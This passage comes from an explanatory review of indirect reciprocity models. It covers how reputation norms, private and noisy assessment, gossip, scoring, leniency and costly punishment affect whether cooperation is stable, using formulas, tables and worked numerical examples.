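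It is less clear how observers should judge a donor who refuses to help someone the observers know nothing about. Under a suspicious norm they give the donor a bad reputation, while under a trustful norm they assume that the donor had a good reason. If donor and observer either both know the recipient's reputation or both don't, only suspicious norms keep cooperation stable, and the threshold is still q > c/b.

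If people know reputations independently of each other, trustful norms can also work, but they require q² > c/b. Refusing to help a good person then harms the refuser only if the observer knew that the person was good and a later donor knows that the refuser is bad. With b = 3 and c = 1, people must know 58 per cent of reputations instead of 33 per cent. Where trustful norms are stable, though, people earn more under them, because fewer donors undeservedly lose their good reputation.

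Suspicious norms have a different weakness. A donor may refuse to help a recipient it knows is bad, but an observer who doesn't know this will see the refusal as unjustified. If b is large enough, donors do better by helping everyone than by risking a bad reputation, so unconditional helpers can invade. This requires b to be more than 4c under the suspicious version of simple standing and more than 8c under the suspicious version of stern judging.

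People who care little about the future need better information. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models agents who learn from their own payoffs and give the next round a weight between 0 and 1 relative to the present one. Under image scoring, agents who always refused bad recipients learned to help good ones only if this weight multiplied by q exceeded c/b. With b = 3, c = 1 and a weight of one half, they would have to know more than two thirds of reputations.

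### Unseen acts

Cooperation suffers less when people miss an act than when they forget a reputation. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, assume that a donor's reputation stays the same if nobody sees the act. Suppose people see one act in ten. A refusal is then a tenth as likely to give the donor a bad reputation, but that reputation lasts ten times as long on average, because people take longer to see the donor help. The two effects cancel exactly, so cooperation is stable under the same conditions as if people saw every act. Nothing offsets the harm from forgetting a reputation, because discriminators treat people of unknown reputation as good.

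The cancellation requires people to play long enough for a lasting bad reputation to hurt them. It also requires everyone to agree about reputations, because observers who judge separately disagree more when they share fewer observations. Finally, it assumes that donors can't tell whether anyone is watching.

If they can tell, they may help in public and refuse in private. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2015), in *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions*, worked out when such hypocrisy fails. Let s be the chance that other people find out about a private act, and a the average chance that they find out about any act, public or private. Refusing a good recipient in private saves c. With probability s it also earns a bad name, which costs b per round for about 1/a rounds, until others see the refuser help. Honest helping is therefore stable if

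sb/a > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, sustaining honesty in private requires others to discover 5 per cent of private acts if one tenth of encounters are public, 20 per cent if half are, and 31 per cent if nine tenths are. The requirement rises because people can quickly repair a bad reputation when most encounters are public.

### Can a bare record be enough?

To apply stern judging, observers must know the recipient's reputation, which depends on how the recipient treated others, on those people's reputations, and so on. Image scoring and generous scoring use only a record of each person's own acts. Schmid and colleagues showed that nobody can do better by switching from generous scoring to any other strategy, but neither scoring rule gives people a positive reason to refuse bad recipients.

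Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, looked for bare records that do give people a positive reason. In their model, both players act at once, and payoffs are scaled so that mutual help earns 1 and mutual refusal earns 0. Let t be the temptation to refuse a partner who helps, and L the loss from helping a partner who refuses. A refusal leaves the same mark on the record whether the partner helps or refuses. Players will therefore want to help good partners and refuse bad ones only if refusing a good partner is less tempting than refusing a bad one, so t must be smaller than L. Mobbing a predator meets this condition because it is less dangerous when others join in.

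In the donation game, helping costs c whatever the partner does, so t and L both equal c/(b − c), which is 0.5 when b = 3 and c = 1. Because they are equal, people who see only a bare record can't strictly prefer to discriminate.

Where L is sufficiently larger than t, a simple count of refusals can work. Two players help each other if both have fewer than some fixed number of refusals on record, and otherwise both refuse. Anyone who reaches the limit stays bad for life. The limit has to be high enough that accidents don't ruin most people, but low enough that someone with a clean record can't keep refusing safely. Clark and colleagues found that cooperation can meet both requirements when lives are long and errors are rare only if

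t < L/(1 + L).

The share of cooperators can then approach L/(1 + L). If t is 0.5, L must exceed 1, and at L = 2.5 up to 71 per cent of players can cooperate.

A little more information makes records much more useful. In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021) considered records that list both a person's past actions and how each partner acted towards them. Observers can then tell whether someone refused to help a partner who also refused or one who helped, without looking up the partner's own record. When lives are long and errors are rare, this is enough to sustain mutual help in any Prisoner's Dilemma. Clark and colleagues give eBay as an example of a site that shows only how a person has behaved, whereas Airbnb users can also look up the feedback their partner left about others. The extra information doesn't help in a one-sided donation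 game, because the recipient takes no action that could be recorded.

### Neighbours and strangers

Kawakatsu and colleagues found a way to protect discriminators under image scoring without recording anything about recipients. In their model, everyone belongs to a small neighbourhood in a very large population. People play tit-for-tat with neighbours, whose last acts they remember, and help strangers with a good public reputation. Acts towards both neighbours and strangers affect that reputation.

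Encounters with strangers keep refusers out. A refuser and its tit-for-tat neighbour soon refuse each other and earn nothing from each other, so the neighbour can do better than the refuser only by earning more from strangers. If most encounters are local, the neighbour loses this advantage because its constant refusals ruin its own reputation too.

Encounters with neighbours stop unconditional helpers from spreading. An unconditional helper gives its neighbour a reason to keep helping, and the neighbour earns a good reputation by doing so. Strangers then often help the neighbour, but it rarely has to help them because most have bad reputations. If enough encounters are local, the neighbour does better than the unconditional helper.

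When neighbourhoods are pairs, some intermediate share of local encounters keeps both types out if

b/c > 1/[(1 − 2m)(1 − e)].

This is the same threshold as for stern judging when observers never mistake refusal for help. If 10 per cent of assessments are reversed and 10 per cent of intended help fails, b must be more than about 1.39 times c. With b = 3 and c = 1, the model's equations give a range of about 42 to 54 per cent of encounters.

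But the members of a population that keeps invaders out may still rarely help each other. In this model intended help can fail but nobody ever helps by accident, so tit-for-tat neighbours eventually stop helping each other. With half of all encounters local and the same 10 per cent error rates, people help in only about 7 per cent of encounters. The stability test is also narrow because it compares an invader only with its own neighbours. Someone in an ordinary neighbourhood could still gain by switching to unconditional help. In larger neighbourhoods there may be no share of local play that keeps both types out.

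A more forgiving rule is to help a neighbour who either helped last time or has a good public reputation. If both error rates are 1.25 per cent and half of all encounters are local, people following this rule help about 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent under tit-for-tat. Kawakatsu and colleagues found that at these error rates the forgiving rule can also keep out both refusers and unconditional helpers, for some shares of local encounters. With error rates of 20 per cent, it could do so in neighbourhoods of three but not in pairs.

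### Who pays for the information

Watching people and keeping records take time and effort. Suppose discriminators share a list of reputations and each is expected to contribute k towards its upkeep. Someone who uses the list without contributing helps the same people, earns the same reputation and ends up k ahead. However small k is, contributors become rarer until nobody maintains the list, and cooperation collapses. Suzuki and Kimura drew attention to this problem in 2013. It is the same second-order free-rider problem that punishment faces, and it arises here even though discriminators impose no fines.

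Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, borrow a remedy from punishment funds. Everyone has the chance to pay before the helping starts. The record then marks those who didn't pay as "nasty", and discriminators refuse to help them, however generous they have been to others. Refusing a nasty person counts as justified. Under simple standing or stern judging, a population of paying discriminators is stable if

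k < (b − c)(1 − e)/(1 + e).

If b = 3, c = 1 and 5 per cent of intended help fails, k can be as high as 1.8, which is most of the gain of 2 from mutual help. In an example with b = 1.5, c = 1 and k = 0.3, discriminators who paid k took over in about 61 per cent of starting mixtures.

Some discriminators might pay their own share but still help non-payers who have otherwise behaved well. If nobody ever fails to pay by mistake, selection does not remove these lenient payers, and they can become common through drift. Preliminary results by Sasaki and colleagues suggest that selection would favor the stricter discriminators if people occasionally failed to pay by mistake.

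The remedy suits a record that someone administers, such as a credit register, because the administrator can see who has paid. It is harder to apply to gossip, since nobody can easily tell whether a villager has watched other people carefully or just repeated a friend's opinion.

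## What happens when people disagree about a reputation

People who form their own opinions of each other will sometimes disagree. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, give three reasons: people see different acts, make different mistakes, and may judge by different rules. When opinions are private, most of the "leading eight" norms fail to keep cooperation stable, even if everybody follows the same norm.

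### How one mistake spreads

Suppose Ann, Bob, Cara and Dan follow stern judging and think well of one another. Bob helps Dan, but Cara mistakes this for a refusal, so she alone now thinks Bob is bad. What happens next depends on who meets whom:

| Next encounter | Cara's opinion of the donor | The others' opinion of the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Bob helps Ann | Good | Good |
| Ann helps Bob | Bad | Good |
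| Cara refuses Bob | Good | Bad |

In the first case the disagreement ends. In the second, Cara believes that Ann helped a bad person, so she now thinks badly of Ann as well as Bob. In the third, Cara thinks she was right to refuse, but the others think she refused a good person. Under stern judging, an observer approves of a donor only if they agree about the recipient, so a disagreement about Bob leads to a disagreement about whoever next helps or refuses him.

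Schmid (2021), in *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information*, calculates that under stern judging, a group of N people has a 1/N chance of never recovering from a single misperception, assuming everyone sees every later act correctly. If the group never recovers, the person who made the mistake ends up thinking everyone else is bad, and everyone else thinks the same of that person. Larger groups are more likely to recover but take longer, on average about 4 encounters in a group of 4 and 175 in a group of 50.

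Disagreement does less harm under simple standing, where any act towards a bad recipient counts as good. Cara therefore still thinks well of Ann after Ann helps Bob, and Bob regains his good reputation with Cara the next time he helps anybody. The group always recovers, and a large group usually does so without any further refusals, whereas under stern judging each misperception leads to one more refusal on average.

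In practice, new mistakes occur before people have sorted out the old ones. Let h be the share of all opinions that are good, and suppose that people's opinions are independent. Two people then agree about a recipient with probability A = h² + (1 − h)². Under stern judging, an observer approves of a donor when they agree, unless the observer makes a mistake, which happens with probability m. So h has to satisfy

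h = (1 − m)A + m(1 − A).

If m is above zero but below one half, the only solution between 0 and 1 is h = 1/2, so stern judges' opinions end up no more informative than a coin toss, however rare mistakes are.

### The leading eight without shared opinions

*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) simulated all of the leading eight under these conditions. Nobody discussed what they had seen. Each bystander had a 90 per cent chance of seeing an act, and each one who saw it had a 5 per cent chance of mistaking help for refusal or refusal for help.

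Hilbe and colleagues first fixed the population at 90 players, a third of whom followed one of the norms, a third always helped and a third always refused. They then let 50 players choose among the same three strategies, with b = 5 and c = 1. Players tended to copy others who earned more, and rarely tried something new. The first two columns below come from the fixed population and the last from the evolving one:

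| Norm | Followers who seem good to other followers | Refusers who seem good to followers | Share of time players used the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 88% | 8% | 30% |
| Consistent standing | 57% | 10% | 89% |
| Simple standing | 90% | 31% | 0.5% |
| L4 | 87% | 31% | 0.1% |
| L5 | 65% | 42% | 0.5% |
| Stern judging | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Staying | 86% | 5% | 24% |
| Judging | 0% | 0% | 50% |

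Followers of stern judging could not tell each other from refusers. Followers of the judging norm gave everyone, including themselves, a bad reputation, so they never helped and earned the same as refusers. Under simple standing, L4 and L5, the problem is instead that refusers gain a good reputation by refusing to help each other. Once refusers had taken over, these norms almost never recovered.

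Only the consistent standing norm did well, and even then players rarely helped in more than about 65 per cent of encounters. Its followers take a long time to settle disagreements and make new mistakes in the meantime. It could also lose to a norm that differed from it in a single judgement. These results depend on the invaders and payoffs in the model, but they show that a norm can succeed under public assessment and fail when people judge for themselves.

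### Why agreement matters

Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, found that two numbers determine whether a person does better by following a norm. The first, h, is the share of opinions that are good, and the second, h_G, is the chance that one person thinks someone is good given that another person does. h_G equals h if opinions are independent, and rises to 1 under public assessment, where everyone holds the same opinion.

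Suppose Ann is deciding whether to help Bob while Cara watches. Cara may later be able to help Ann, so Cara's opinion of Bob matters for Ann's reputation. Ann would like to help Bob if Cara thinks he is good, and to refuse if Cara thinks he is bad and would approve of a refusal. But Ann knows only her own opinion. If opinions are independent, she cannot infer Cara's from her own, so the expected return from helping is the same whether she thinks Bob is good or bad. She should therefore help everybody if that return exceeds c and nobody if it is less than c.

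To put this in symbols, let g₁ be how much helping raises the donor's chance of a good name with an observer who thinks the recipient is good. Let g₀ be the same for an observer who thinks the recipient is bad. Among discriminators a good name is worth b, as it was under public assessment. Discriminating is then the best choice if

- b[h_G g₁ + (1 − h_G)g₀] > c when the donor thinks the recipient is good, and
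- b[h_B g₁ + (1 − h_B)g₀] < c when the donor thinks the recipient is bad.

Here h_B is the chance that the observer thinks the recipient is good, given that the donor thinks the recipient is bad. It equals h(1 − h_G)/(1 − h), because the case where only the observer thinks the recipient is good is as likely as the case where only the donor does. If opinions are independent, h_G and h_B both equal h, so the two left-hand sides are equal and one cannot be above c while the other is below it. Image scoring fails under public assessment for the same reason.

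The exception is a norm for which both sides exactly equal c, such as generous scoring, but drift can undermine it. Therefore, no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable when people form their opinions independently, and Murase and Hilbe show that this also holds for more complicated norms. People with independent opinions cannot distinguish someone who follows the norm from someone who helps at random just as often.

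The proof doesn't rule out cooperation, because it covers only populations with at most two strategies. In earlier models, followers of simple standing and unconditional helpers could coexist and keep refusers out. Murase and Hilbe do not know whether such mixtures would survive a wider range of invaders. Opinions are also fully independent only in the extreme case where a single person sees each act and tells nobody.

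### When a larger benefit hurts

At the other extreme, everyone sees every act but judges it separately. Under simple standing, this produces nearly full agreement. Under stern judging, h_G is still only one half, because small differences of opinion keep multiplying. When a donor helps someone they think is good, half the observers approve and the other half disapprove. Helping therefore brings no reputational gain on average, so stern judging is unstable however large b is.

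Under simple standing, if mistakes are rare, h is about 1 − 2m and h_G is about 1 − m. With m = 0.01, about 2 per cent of opinions are bad. Half of these are mistakes made by only one person. The other half concern people who acted on such a mistake and refused to help somebody nearly everyone else thought was good, so nearly everyone now condemns them for refusing.

If Ann thinks Bob is bad, there is therefore a one-half chance that almost everyone else thinks he is good. Refusing to help him saves her c, but half the time she loses a good reputation, which is worth b. She should refuse only if b/2 < c. Since helping good recipients is worthwhile only if b > c, simple standing is stable when b/c is between about 1 and 2.

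With b = 1.5 and c = 1, Ann expects to lose 0.75 through her reputation if she refuses Bob, which is less than the 1 she saves. With b = 3 she expects to lose 1.5, so she does better to help him even though she thinks he is bad. A larger benefit makes a good reputation more valuable, so refusing someone whom others still like becomes riskier. Simple standing doesn't penalise Ann for helping Bob, so unconditional helpers can invade, and refusers can follow.

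In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) tested all 16 second-order assessment rules against each other. Only three could be stable: simple standing, shunning (within a narrow range of payoffs) and the rule that calls everyone bad. With m = 0.1, simple standing kept out every rival at b/c = 3, above Murase and Hilbe's limit. The results differ because the two models define an unconditional helper differently. In Murase and Hilbe's model, the helper never refuses anyone. In Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's, it tries to judge everyone good but misjudges a tenth of recipients and refuses to help them, which damages its own reputation. When b was at least 20 times c, even these less reliable helpers could invade simple standing.

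### How much gossip is enough

People can reduce disagreement by talking. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, start with independent opinions, since each observer judges a donor on a randomly chosen act. People then gossip for a number of rounds. In every round, each person adopts the opinion that a randomly chosen peer holds of Bob, and does the same for everyone else in the population. If t is the number of rounds divided by the size of the population, Murase and Hilbe give the effect as

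1 − h_G = (1 − h)e^(−t).

At t = 0 opinions are independent, and as t grows h_G approaches 1. Under stern judging, g₁ = 1 − 2m and g₀ = −(1 − 2m), so helping a good recipient is worthwhile only if

b(1 − 2m)(2h_G − 1) > c.

With b = 3, c = 1 and m = 0.02, h_G has to exceed 0.674, and stern judging produces an h of 0.602. The formula then gives e^(−t) = 0.326/0.398 = 0.82, so t must be at least about 0.20. In a group of 50, that is ten rounds of gossip between one set of observations and the next.

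More gossip lowers the benefit that stern judging needs and makes people help more often. Since discriminators help everyone they think is good, h is also the share of encounters in which they help:

| Gossip (t) | Good opinions (h) | Chance that a second person agrees (h_G) | Stable if b/c exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | Never stable |
| 0.1 | 55% | 59% | 5.6 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 68% | 3.0 |
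| 0.4 | 72% | 81% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 94% | 98% | 1.1 |
| Unlimited | 98% | 100% | 1.04 |

Gossip just above the critical amount keeps invaders out, but people still refuse to help in about four out of ten encounters. Near-full cooperation requires around five times as much gossip. Kawakatsu and colleagues considered only unconditional helpers and refusers as invaders, but Murase and Hilbe show that the same amount of gossip protects stern judging against every other action rule.

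The model assumes that talking doesn't lower anyone's payoff, that people repeat what they think, and that everyone can talk to everyone. If the population is instead split into K equally large groups that share opinions internally but not with each other, a donor and an observer belong to the same group with probability 1/K, and e^(−t) in the formula becomes 1 − 1/K. With the payoffs above, stern judging can then survive with five such groups but not with six. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) likewise finds that dividing gossip among more groups can destabilise stern judging, though less easily if people mostly interact within their own group. Simple standing kept refusers out regardless of the number of groups.

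Murase and Hilbe expect agreement to be harder to reach in larger groups. But in the model in *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network*, cooperators needed at least five stages of gossip to outcompete refusers in groups of 4, and only two in groups of 20. People in that model used gossip to identify refusers and avoid them as partners. A larger group may need less gossip to expose a refuser but more to reach agreement about everyone's reputation.

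### Listening to one source

People can agree much faster if they consult the same source. In a second version of Kawakatsu and colleagues' model, each person has a chance Q of adopting the opinion of one randomly chosen member of the population. A donor and an observer have both done so with probability Q², and this has the same effect as peer-to-peer gossip with

t = −log(1 − Q²).

The critical amount of 0.20 corresponds to a Q of about 0.42. If 42 per cent of people ask the same person about Bob, stern judging gains as much stability as it would from ten rounds of gossip in a group of 50. This works even though the source makes as many mistakes as everyone else, because the people who listen to it share those mistakes and can therefore see each other's refusals as justified.

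In 2021 Arunas Radzvilavicius and colleagues modelled a public institution that monitors people and broadcasts their reputations. If everyone follows its verdicts, they share the same opinions again and the leading eight work as their discoverers intended. But people must trust the institution enough to set aside what they saw themselves, and somebody has to fund it.

An observer can also judge someone by that person's opinion of the recipient instead of their own. Suppose Ann helps Bob because she thinks he is good, while Cara thinks he is bad. If Cara judges Ann by Ann's opinion of Bob, she approves. Radzvilavicius and colleagues called this empathy in an earlier model, and Kawakatsu and colleagues show that it is mathematically equivalent to consulting a common source when observers make a share Q² of their judgements this way. In the running example, 18 per cent would be enough. But Cara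 has to know what Ann thought, and whenever Ann refuses to help, she has a reason to claim that she believed the recipient was bad.

### Scores in place of good and bad

Unlike these remedies, keeping a running score makes an individual's judgement more reliable, because one mistake need not turn a good reputation into a bad one. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) tried this with scores from −5 to 5 in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*. Observers add a point for each act the norm approves of and subtract one for each act it condemns, and they treat anyone with a score of at least zero as good. Someone with the top score would need six bad marks in a row to lose their good reputation.

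The rest of the set-up matched Hilbe and colleagues' simulations. Players now used standing, consistent standing and staying more than 80 per cent of the time, and judging nearly 70 per cent. Under the first three norms, they helped in almost 90 per cent of encounters. This stayed above 80 per cent when observers misread one act in ten. Stern judging still failed completely, and simple standing, L4 and L5 improved only slightly.

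In the four successful norms, a bad person who refuses to help another bad person stays bad. Schmid and colleagues conclude that a norm must not be "gullible", meaning it must not let refusers earn a good name by refusing each other. This need not contradict Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's finding that simple standing can be stable under private assessment, because the two studies used different tests. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki asked whether a norm can survive once everyone follows it, while Schmid and colleagues' simulations also required it to return after refusers had taken over.

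A finer scale also protects undeserved good reputations, so people go on helping refusers for longer. The four successful norms all did best with an intermediate number of levels. Players used consistent standing 46 per cent of the time with three levels, compared with 89 per cent with two. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* describes a related drawback: cooperation needs a higher ratio of benefit to cost if opinions react only weakly to what people do. Schmid and colleagues also assume that everyone uses the same scale and draws the line between good and bad at the same point.

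### Leniency

Forgiveness is less useful when people disagree about reputations than it is in direct reciprocity. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* examines two kinds. In the first, observers sometimes give a donor a good name when the norm calls for a bad one. Each observer forgives separately, which creates new disagreements. According to Schmid's thesis, this kind of forgiveness reduced cooperation under all of the leading eight norms. In the second, donors sometimes help people they think are bad. Everyone can see this help, so it causes less disagreement. It sometimes raised cooperation slightly, but the norms still failed to evolve.

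Leniency can succeed when people base it on more evidence. In 2024 Sebastián Michel-Mata and colleagues modelled observers who look at several of a person's acts before forming an opinion and tolerate some bad ones, a rule they summed up as "look twice, forgive once". Suppose an observer misreads 5 per cent of acts. Someone who always helps will seem bad 5 per cent of the time after one observation, but will seem to have refused both times in only 0.25 per cent of cases after two. Someone who always refuses will still be judged bad about 90 per cent of the time. Because observers are right more often, they also agree more often, without having to talk to each other or trust an institution.

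Ulrich Berger's tolerant version of image scoring worked the same way. Michel-Mata and colleagues extended the idea to second-order norms and found that selection favoured using several observations, though usually not all those available. The approach depends on having plenty of information about each person, because an observer can't apply it to someone they have seen only once.

### When people lie

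Gossip can also be deliberately false. Ann may praise her brother or slander a rival, and someone who refused to help has a reason to hide it.

A lie that everybody believes does not cause disagreement. If the whole village wrongly thinks Bob is bad, it also agrees that people may refuse to help him. But helping no longer reliably earns a good reputation. If such lies reverse reputations at random, making refusers look good as often as they make helpers look bad, they have the same effect as a larger m. With b = 3 and c = 1, stern judging can then withstand lies about up to a third of reputations. A lie that only some people believe does less damage to Bob but divides opinion about him, and stern judging then divides opinion about those who deal with him.

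Real lies are unlikely to be random. Kawakatsu and colleagues found that biased gossip can help or hinder cooperation, depending on whether it makes people look better or worse and by how much. In a model by Michele Gelfand and colleagues, described by Stanford University (2024), gossip deterred people from acting selfishly, but cooperation thrived only when the gossip was accurate.

*Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* uses fitness interdependence, the extent to which one person's success depends on another's, to explain why anyone would gossip truthfully. If Ann depends on Dan, she has reason to warn him about someone who refuses to help, but if that person is her brother, she may gain more by keeping quiet. Slander is also risky, since the victim may find out who started it and retaliate.

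Listeners can protect themselves by comparing stories, and *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* examines this possible safeguard. If each of three independent reports has a 20 per cent chance of being false, the majority is wrong only about 10 per cent of the time. But if all three people heard the story from the same liar, asking all of them is no better than asking one. In the gossip models, copying each other's opinions brings people into agreement, but it also leaves them with fewer independent reports to check.

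## Is refusing help enough, or must offenders be punished?

Many researchers who study reputation think that refusing to help offenders is better than punishing them, because a donor who refuses keeps c, while a donor who punishes gives up some payoff to do harm. With b = 3 and c = 1, refusing leaves the donor and recipient together 2 worse off than helping would. If the donor also gives up 1 to reduce the recipient's payoff by 3, they are together 6 worse off than if the donor had helped.

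Researchers who favour punishment reply that refusal is often too weak, since people who need few favours lose little when others withhold them. In a group effort, refusing to contribute also harms those who did their share. If six farmers maintain an irrigation channel and one shirks, the other five can't stop maintaining it without losing their own water.

### Refusing private help to shirkers

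The farmers have another option if they also help each other individually, because they can keep maintaining the channel and refuse the shirker help with his harvest. Panchanathan and Boyd (2004), in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, modelled groups of n people who go through two stages:

1. Each member decides once whether to pay C to create a benefit B, which the other members share equally.
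2. In each round of mutual aid, one random member needs help, and each of the others can pay c to give that person b. After every round there is a chance w of another.

As in Sugden's game, members lose good standing by refusing to help someone who deserves it. Contributors can regain it by helping later, but those who don't contribute in the first stage lose it for life. Defectors never contribute or help, Cooperators contribute and try to help everybody, and Shunners contribute but help only people in good standing. Intended help fails with probability e.

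Suppose Ben hasn't contributed and now needs help. A Cooperator helps him and loses c, while a Shunner refuses, keeps c and stays in good standing. The Cooperator, who leaves the sanctioning to others, therefore ends up worse off than the Shunner, which is the reverse of the second-order free-rider problem. Mistakes undermine costly punishment but favour Shunners, who save c whenever they refuse someone who failed to help.

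Shunners are stable against Defectors if

[(n − 1)/n] × (b − c)(1 − e)(1 − we)/(1 − w) > C.

The left-hand side is what a member gains from mutual aid over the life of the group. With b = 3, c = 1, twenty members, an average of ten rounds and 5 per cent of attempts to help failing, it comes to about 17. The threat of exclusion can therefore make people contribute up to 17 times as much to the common good as they give in one act of help. B does not appear in the condition, so exclusion, like fines, can also enforce contributions that produce less than members put in.

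In *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, Fowler (2005) objected that the model leaves out people who contribute in the first stage but never help in the second, and that cooperation breaks down in a simplified version that includes them. But under Panchanathan and Boyd's full rule, these people lose their good standing the first time they refuse someone who deserves help. In a large group without errors, they receive b on average in the first round and nothing afterwards, while Shunners gain b − c in every round. Shunners do better if w > c/b, the same condition as for tit-for-tat. With b = 3 and c = 1, mutual aid only has to last more than one and a half rounds on average, so the objection matters mainly for groups that soon break up.

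### Linking the two games

It is harder to explain why anyone would judge neighbours in need by what those neighbours gave to the common good. Panchanathan and Boyd think mutual aid probably came first, among people they call Reciprocators, who don't contribute to the common good and don't care whether others do, but help anyone who has helped others.

A lone Shunner does badly among Reciprocators. Since nobody else has contributed, the Shunner refuses the first person who needs help. The Reciprocators consider this unjustified and stop helping the Shunner. In a large group with b = 3, c = 1 and ten rounds on average, each Reciprocator gains 20 from mutual aid, while the Shunner gains 3 and loses C by contributing. The Shunner's loss is greater in longer-lasting groups, but a small cluster of Shunners among Defectors does better in them.

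So the model explains how the link lasts but not how it begins. Panchanathan and Boyd suggest that chance or competition between groups could create it, because Shunners can start with less than half the population and still replace Reciprocators if contributions produce more benefit than contributors give up and Shunners can also keep out Defectors.

The link could also weaken once it exists, because people who contribute but ignore whether others do would earn the same as Shunners as long as everyone contributed. They could therefore become common by drift, and shirking would then go unpunished. Panchanathan and Boyd also assume that everybody knows who has done what, so nobody disagrees about which refusals are justified.

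### When refusing one person hurts everyone

When people interact only through a common good, they must decide whether to contribute to a group that includes both good and bad members. In *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated 60 players who met in groups of ten and contributed only if a large enough share of the other nine had good reputations. Observers judged each contribution or refusal by one of the leading eight norms, using the same threshold to decide whether the rest of the group was good. They formed their opinions separately, saw 90 per cent of games and misread 5 per cent of acts.

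A moderate threshold worked best. If it was too low, refusers benefited from others' contributions. If it was too high, people withheld contributions so often that observers could not tell justified refusals from free riding. With a threshold of 90 per cent, followers of simple standing, stern judging, L4 and L5 thought well of more than 70 per cent of the players who never contributed. At the best threshold, all eight norms sustained some cooperation where unconditional contributors would have lost out. Standing, consistent standing, staying and judging did so even when each contribution of 1 returned less than 0.5 to each member.

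A later model supports a much stricter rule. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, assumed public assessment and mostly studied groups of three, in which contributions grow by a factor R before everyone shares them equally. With R = 2 and error rates of 2 per cent, 656 combinations of assessment and action rules were stable and involved some cooperation. Of these, 128 gave players more than 90 per cent of the highest possible gain and remained stable even when R was only 1.1. In all 128, players contribute if both partners are good, and good players hold back if exactly one is bad.

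Critics of refusal are right that this is blunt, because the innocent partner also loses. It does little harm in groups of three if bad reputations are rare. If 2 per cent of people have a bad reputation, a player in a group of three has at least one such partner about 4 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent in a group of twenty. The 2026 study tested only groups of three and four. The 2025 simulations used groups of ten and allowed disagreement, which probably explains why the strictest thresholds did badly there.

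Recovering from mistakes can also be harder in groups than in pairs. Wei and colleagues found that when observers wrongly gave out bad reputations much more often than good ones, a population with too many bad reputations may never recover under 12 of the 128 combinations. Under these combinations, people with a bad reputation can regain a good one only in groups with enough good members, or can hardly regain it at all.

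### What punishment adds to reputation

In a pair, refusal harms only the person it is meant for, so the case for punishment has to be that refusal is too weak. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, tested this by giving donors a third option, to pay α to take β from the recipient. They combined 64 second-order assessment rules with nine action rules. Help was stable only if donors helped good recipients and either refused or punished bad ones. If m is the chance that an assessment is reversed, the conditions are:

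- for refusing bad recipients, (1 − 2m)b > c
- for punishing them, (1 − 2m)(b + β) must exceed both c and α.

Glynatsi and colleagues' method shows where β comes from. A person with a bad name now loses β as well as missing out on b, so a good name is worth b + β instead of b. Punishment therefore keeps cooperation stable at higher error rates. But errors also give innocent people bad names, and each punishment they receive destroys α + β. The table shows average payoffs for b = 3 and c = 1, over one turn in each role, for a mild and a harsh punishment:

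| Assessments reversed | Refuse bad recipients | Pay 0.5 to take 1.5 | Pay 1 to take 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.90 | 1.80 | 1.70 |
| 20% | 1.60 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 1.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 35% | Unstable | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| 40% | Unstable | Unstable | −0.40 |

Wherever refusal is stable, people do better with it than with punishment. The mild punishment is the best option only when observers get between 33 and 39 per cent of reputations wrong. The harsh punishment is never best, because once errors are common enough to make refusal unstable, people would be better off if nobody helped or punished anyone. Rearranging the conditions shows that punishment can be best only if α + β is less than b + c.

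A population may still get stuck with a norm that wastes resources on punishment. Ohtsuki and colleagues simulated two groups, one that refused to help people with bad reputations and one that punished them, and let people move to the other group if its members earned more. The norm of refusing help soon replaced the norm of punishing.

Punishment does better under a different kind of error, in which observers mistake refusals for help. Murase (2024), in *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability*, studied this error, which happens with probability d. If reversed assessments are very rare, refusing bad recipients keeps cooperation stable when (1 − d)b > c, and punishing them does so when (1 − d)(b + β) > c and b + β > α. With b = 3, c = 1 and the harsh punishment, the highest d at which cooperation is stable rises from 67 to 83 per cent. The threat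 of punishment discourages refusals, but people rarely have to carry it out because hidden refusals don't give innocent people bad reputations. Average payoffs therefore stay close to 2.

Kim and Murase find the same when people don't know everyone's reputation. If donors help anyone whose reputation they don't know, the harsh punishment halves the share of reputations they must know, from a third to a sixth. Punishment works poorly against reversed assessments and help that fails by accident, because both lead people to punish those who meant well.

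Punishment can also make some forgiving norms stable. The secondary sixteen let bad donors regain a good name without having to help, and are normally stable only if b > 2c. If good donors punish bad recipients and errors are rare, b + β only has to exceed both 2c and c + α, so b = 1.5 and c = 1 are enough with the mild punishment. Glynatsi and colleagues also found norms in which bad donors regain their good name by giving up α themselves, and interpret this as an apology. It is a strange apology, because in their model the recipient also loses β.

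All these results assume that everyone agrees about reputations. If Ann punishes Bob but Cara thinks Bob is good, Cara may see the punishment as an unprovoked attack. The models also leave out retaliation, which the experiments with students in Athens and Muscat suggest can be serious.

### When people can use both

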